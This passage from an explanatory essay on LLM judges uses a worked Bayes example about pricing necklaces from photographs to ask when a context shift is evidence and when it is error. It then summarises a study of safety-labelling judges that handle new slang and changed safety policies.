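|---|---|---|---|
| Formal dress | 60 | 180 | $65 |
| Anything else | 40 | 720 | $29 |
| All | 100 | 900 | $38 |

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the evidence occurs with one kind of necklace than with the other. The odds that a necklace is expensive start at 1 to 9. Formal dress is three times as common with expensive necklaces as with cheap ones (60% against 20%), so the odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The best estimate of the average value is then 0.25 × $200 + 0.75 × $20 = $65.

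A judge that gave $38 for every photograph would show no context effect, but it would undervalue the necklaces in formal photographs by an average of $27. Its ratio between formal and other photographs would be 1, when the correct ratio is about 2.2. A photograph of a necklace lying flat is also evidence here, because it lowers the best estimate from $38 to $29. It can still serve as a neutral baseline for measuring a shift, but the best estimate when the setting is unknown remains $38.

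Now suppose an experimenter takes the same 1,000 necklaces and tosses a coin to decide whether to photograph each one on someone in formal dress or lying flat. Half of the expensive necklaces and half of the cheap ones get the formal photograph, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 9, and the correct price is $38 for both kinds of photograph. If the judge still gives prices of $65 and $29, it is $27 too high on the formal photographs and $9 too low on the flat ones, so the whole context effect is now error.

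Contrast can be correct too. If a mug looks glossy in a dim kitchen, the gloss probably comes from the glaze. If it looks equally glossy under studio lights, the lights may cause some of the gloss, so a careful appraiser would give a lower price. The direction of a shift therefore doesn't show whether the judge used the evidence well.

### When nobody tells the judge about the coin toss

One objection to such experiments is that only the experimenter knows the setting was assigned at random and is therefore uninformative. The judge sees an ordinary photograph with no sign of the coin toss. If most photographs like it come from real sellers, $65 is still the best answer the judge can give. The same is true of the random prior scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, because the prompt presented them as a genuine record.

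The objection is right that a shift under random assignment doesn't prove poor reasoning. How far a judge should move its estimate depends on what it can infer about the photograph's origin. A judge that thought the photograph was equally likely to have come from a real listing or been assigned by a coin toss would expect formal photographs for 55% of the expensive necklaces and 35% of the cheap ones. That would give a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and a best estimate of about $47.

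But the experiment still measures how much the setting changes the price of the same necklace, which matters to a buyer whether or not the judge reasoned well. The link between setting and value can also disappear outside an experiment. If sellers of cheap necklaces learn that formal dress raises the price and use it 60% of the time, the setting no longer distinguishes their necklaces from the expensive ones. The correct price for a necklace in a formal photograph is then $38, and a judge that learned from older listings will be wrong about every such photograph.

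Telling the judge that a coin toss decided the setting answers the objection more directly. If a formal photograph still raises the price, the judge is either failing to apply that statement or treating it as possibly false. Jhang similarly attributed anchors to an unrelated random-number generator. As with any added instruction, the prompt with the neutral photograph needs the same statement.

Random assignment can't show whether using context makes a judge more accurate in normal work. An experimenter could test this by collecting real listings with known sale prices and having the judge price each one twice, once from the original photograph and once with the setting cropped out. If the errors are smaller with the original photographs, the setting is useful evidence on that site, even if a random-assignment experiment finds a large shift. For Lee's necklace, Claude's formal-to-flat ratio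 of 3.30 should be compared with the ratio of actual prices between similar-looking necklaces that real sellers photographed in those two ways.

### Judges that ignore useful context

In some tasks the judge needs the context to get the right answer. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges that label users' prompts safe or unsafe. One dataset contained 194 English prompts with slang or references from after July 2024, which many of the judges had probably not seen in training. Each judge saw the prompts alone, with a correct explanation of the new term, or with an explanation meant for a different prompt.

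The correct explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. The irrelevant ones, which control for the presence effect, didn't notably lower it. The shares of "unsafe" verdicts in the three conditions would show whether the judges became stricter or more lenient, which F1 scores don't.

Among the judges, GPT-OSS improved by 0.09, while Qwen3 got slightly worse. On a second dataset, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining regional terms didn't consistently help, and judges kept the same verdict on over 70% of the prompts. The unchanged verdicts may be reasonable. Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges could already interpret those terms, in which case the explanations gave them no reason to change their verdicts.

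Some researchers describe the use of context as an implicit Bayesian update, in which a judge with a weak prior should shift more than one with a strong prior. They found that verdicts changed more often on prompts with words that are rare in a large collection of web text. This fits the reading of context as evidence, but word frequency is only a rough guide to each judge's prior knowledge.

The judges had more trouble with changed safety policies. A judge should follow these because they are instructions, not context. One policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. They were about as accurate with the original policy as with no policy, which suggests they had mostly been applying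 a standard from their training.

Alloula and colleagues then kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. The judges now changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new policies. They had evidently interpreted much more of the prompts and policies correctly than their original verdicts suggested, and the problem was largely how they used the word "unsafe". Changing the form of the answer can therefore reveal when a scale is too rigid as well as when it shifts but shouldn't.
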